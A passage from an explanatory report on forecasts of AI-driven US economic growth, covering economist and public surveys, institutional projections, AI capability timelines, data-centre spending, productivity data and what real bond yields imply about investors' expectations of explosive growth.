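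Those are reasonable grounds for expecting a delay, but weaker grounds for expecting only 3.5 percent growth two decades later, by which time firms could have built the power stations and reorganised their work. The economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for the late 2040s. The survey is good evidence of the profession's judgements, but it doesn't show how each economist would get from robots that can do almost any job to growth of 3.5 percent.

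People's forecasts of growth may not match their forecasts of AI. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Put into the model, the answers imply median growth of 5.3 percent. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about growth directly, the answer was 2.4 percent. The surveys were some months apart and the model may overstate growth, but it seems likely that many people base their growth forecasts on past growth.

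### Other forecasts and a bet

The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* bases its estimates on measured gains on individual tasks and likely adoption rates, and traces the effects from one industry to another. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework for its estimates. The research organisation RAND simulated an economy from 2025 to 2045 in which self-copying AI agents spread widely, a scenario meant to represent AGI.

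| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | TFP growth 0.25 to 0.6 points a year higher |
| RAND, with AI agents | Economic growth 3.8 points higher |
| Nine government and private forecasts of all US growth, 2025–2029 | 1.9% to 2.8% a year |

Moll has made a public bet on whether growth in US output per person will reach a far higher rate, 15 percent, by 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario for 2030 would exceed that rate. In the simple model of an automated sector described earlier, growth passes 15 percent in the third year, so full automation would have to arrive by about the end of 2030 for the bet's threshold to be met in time. The bet is therefore a good test of whether very fast growth is close, but not of what happens after full automation.

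### When capable AI might arrive

Forecasts of that date differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, updated its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

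In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The median forecast, assuming this happens this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Part of the gap comes from how the two milestones are defined, because replacing AI researchers takes much less than mastering every desk job. But the AI Futures Project also gives substantial odds to something at least as demanding as the panel's milestone before 2028, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap. The project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from the work where AI is most useful.

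Only the early date would leave enough time for the changeover within Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years. Even then, robots would have to follow quickly, because neither date covers the physical work that an industrial explosion needs.

### The data so far

AI's clearest effect on the US economy is still the data-centre boom. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve expect spending to rise further as construction of announced projects speeds up. The companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

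Memory chips and other goods that data centres need have also become more expensive because demand has outgrown production capacity. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because the products now include AI. Carollo and colleagues find that these increases are large enough to raise overall inflation. Binder expects the same thing on a much larger scale at the start of an industrial explosion.

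The effect on productivity is harder to find. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He credits AI, arguing that a new technology raises productivity only after firms have spent years reorganising around it. The Decoder notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. Carollo and colleagues agree that productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but find that most of the rise came before generative AI had spread.

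The current scale of AI use supports the Federal Reserve economists. If AI does or assists with 1.4 percent of work and makes that work about 40 percent more productive, Acemoglu's formula gives a total TFP gain of around 0.3 percent since 2024. Brynjolfsson's figure for a single year is more than one percentage point above the average. AI could explain that whole difference only if people were using it several times as much as these estimates suggest, or getting far more out of each use.

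AI adoption is still rising. Census Bureau surveys found 18 percent of US firms using AI in late 2025, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports a quarter. If use within tasks grew at the same pace, it would rise from 10 percent of cases in mid-2026 to a little over 30 percent by 2030, which is between the modest and substantial scenarios. The comparison is rough because a firm counts as a user whether it uses AI for one task or hundreds.

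These data can't yet show which of the three scenarios is right, because all three start from the same mid-2026 figures and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Axios adds that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

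### What interest rates should show

Financial markets offer a way to test expectations before the growth itself appears. People who expect to be ten times richer in a decade have little reason to save now, and many would like to borrow against their future income. Firms would want to borrow too, to build factories that pay for themselves in a year or two. Both would push up the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation. The saving rule from the section on the changeover, turned round, gives

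real interest rate = ρ + η × growth in consumption per person

where ρ is again the discount rate and η reflects the falling value of extra consumption. With ρ near zero and η at 1.35, the average in the survey of economists cited earlier, consumption growth of 1.5 percent a year implies a real rate of about 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent implies a rate of around 40 percent.

In 2025 the US government paid roughly 2 percent above inflation on its ten-year inflation-protected bonds, as the rule predicts for ordinary growth. Investors evidently did not think explosive growth was likely within ten years. They might still have thought it possible, because a small chance has little effect on bond prices. The table shows the real yield on a ten-year bond if investors expect consumption to grow by 1.5 percent a year for five years and see some chance that it then grows by 30 percent a year for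 the next five.

| Chance of explosive growth from year six | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| Certain | 21% |

A 10 percent chance of much faster growth adds less than a percentage point to yields, because a bond that pays a fixed amount is still valuable to investors in the 90 percent of cases where growth stays ordinary. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move yields by that much, so yields near 2 percent are weak evidence against a 10 percent chance. They are strong evidence that bond investors did not share the AI Futures Project's expectations, unless investors thought the economic effects would take many more years.

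Low interest rates could also persist if the gains went to a small group. In the extreme scenario for 2030, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Workers who feared losing their jobs would save more, which would push interest rates down, while owners' optimism would push them up.

The same rule shows a weakness in that scenario. Growth rises by more than 13 points in the model, but the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. If people expected their consumption to grow as fast as GDP, then under the rule they would demand a return about 18 points higher before they saved enough to pay for the boom. Korinek and colleagues note that their model lacks this link between growth and the return on capital, and they plan to add it. That change could make the investment behind 15 percent growth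 much harder to finance.
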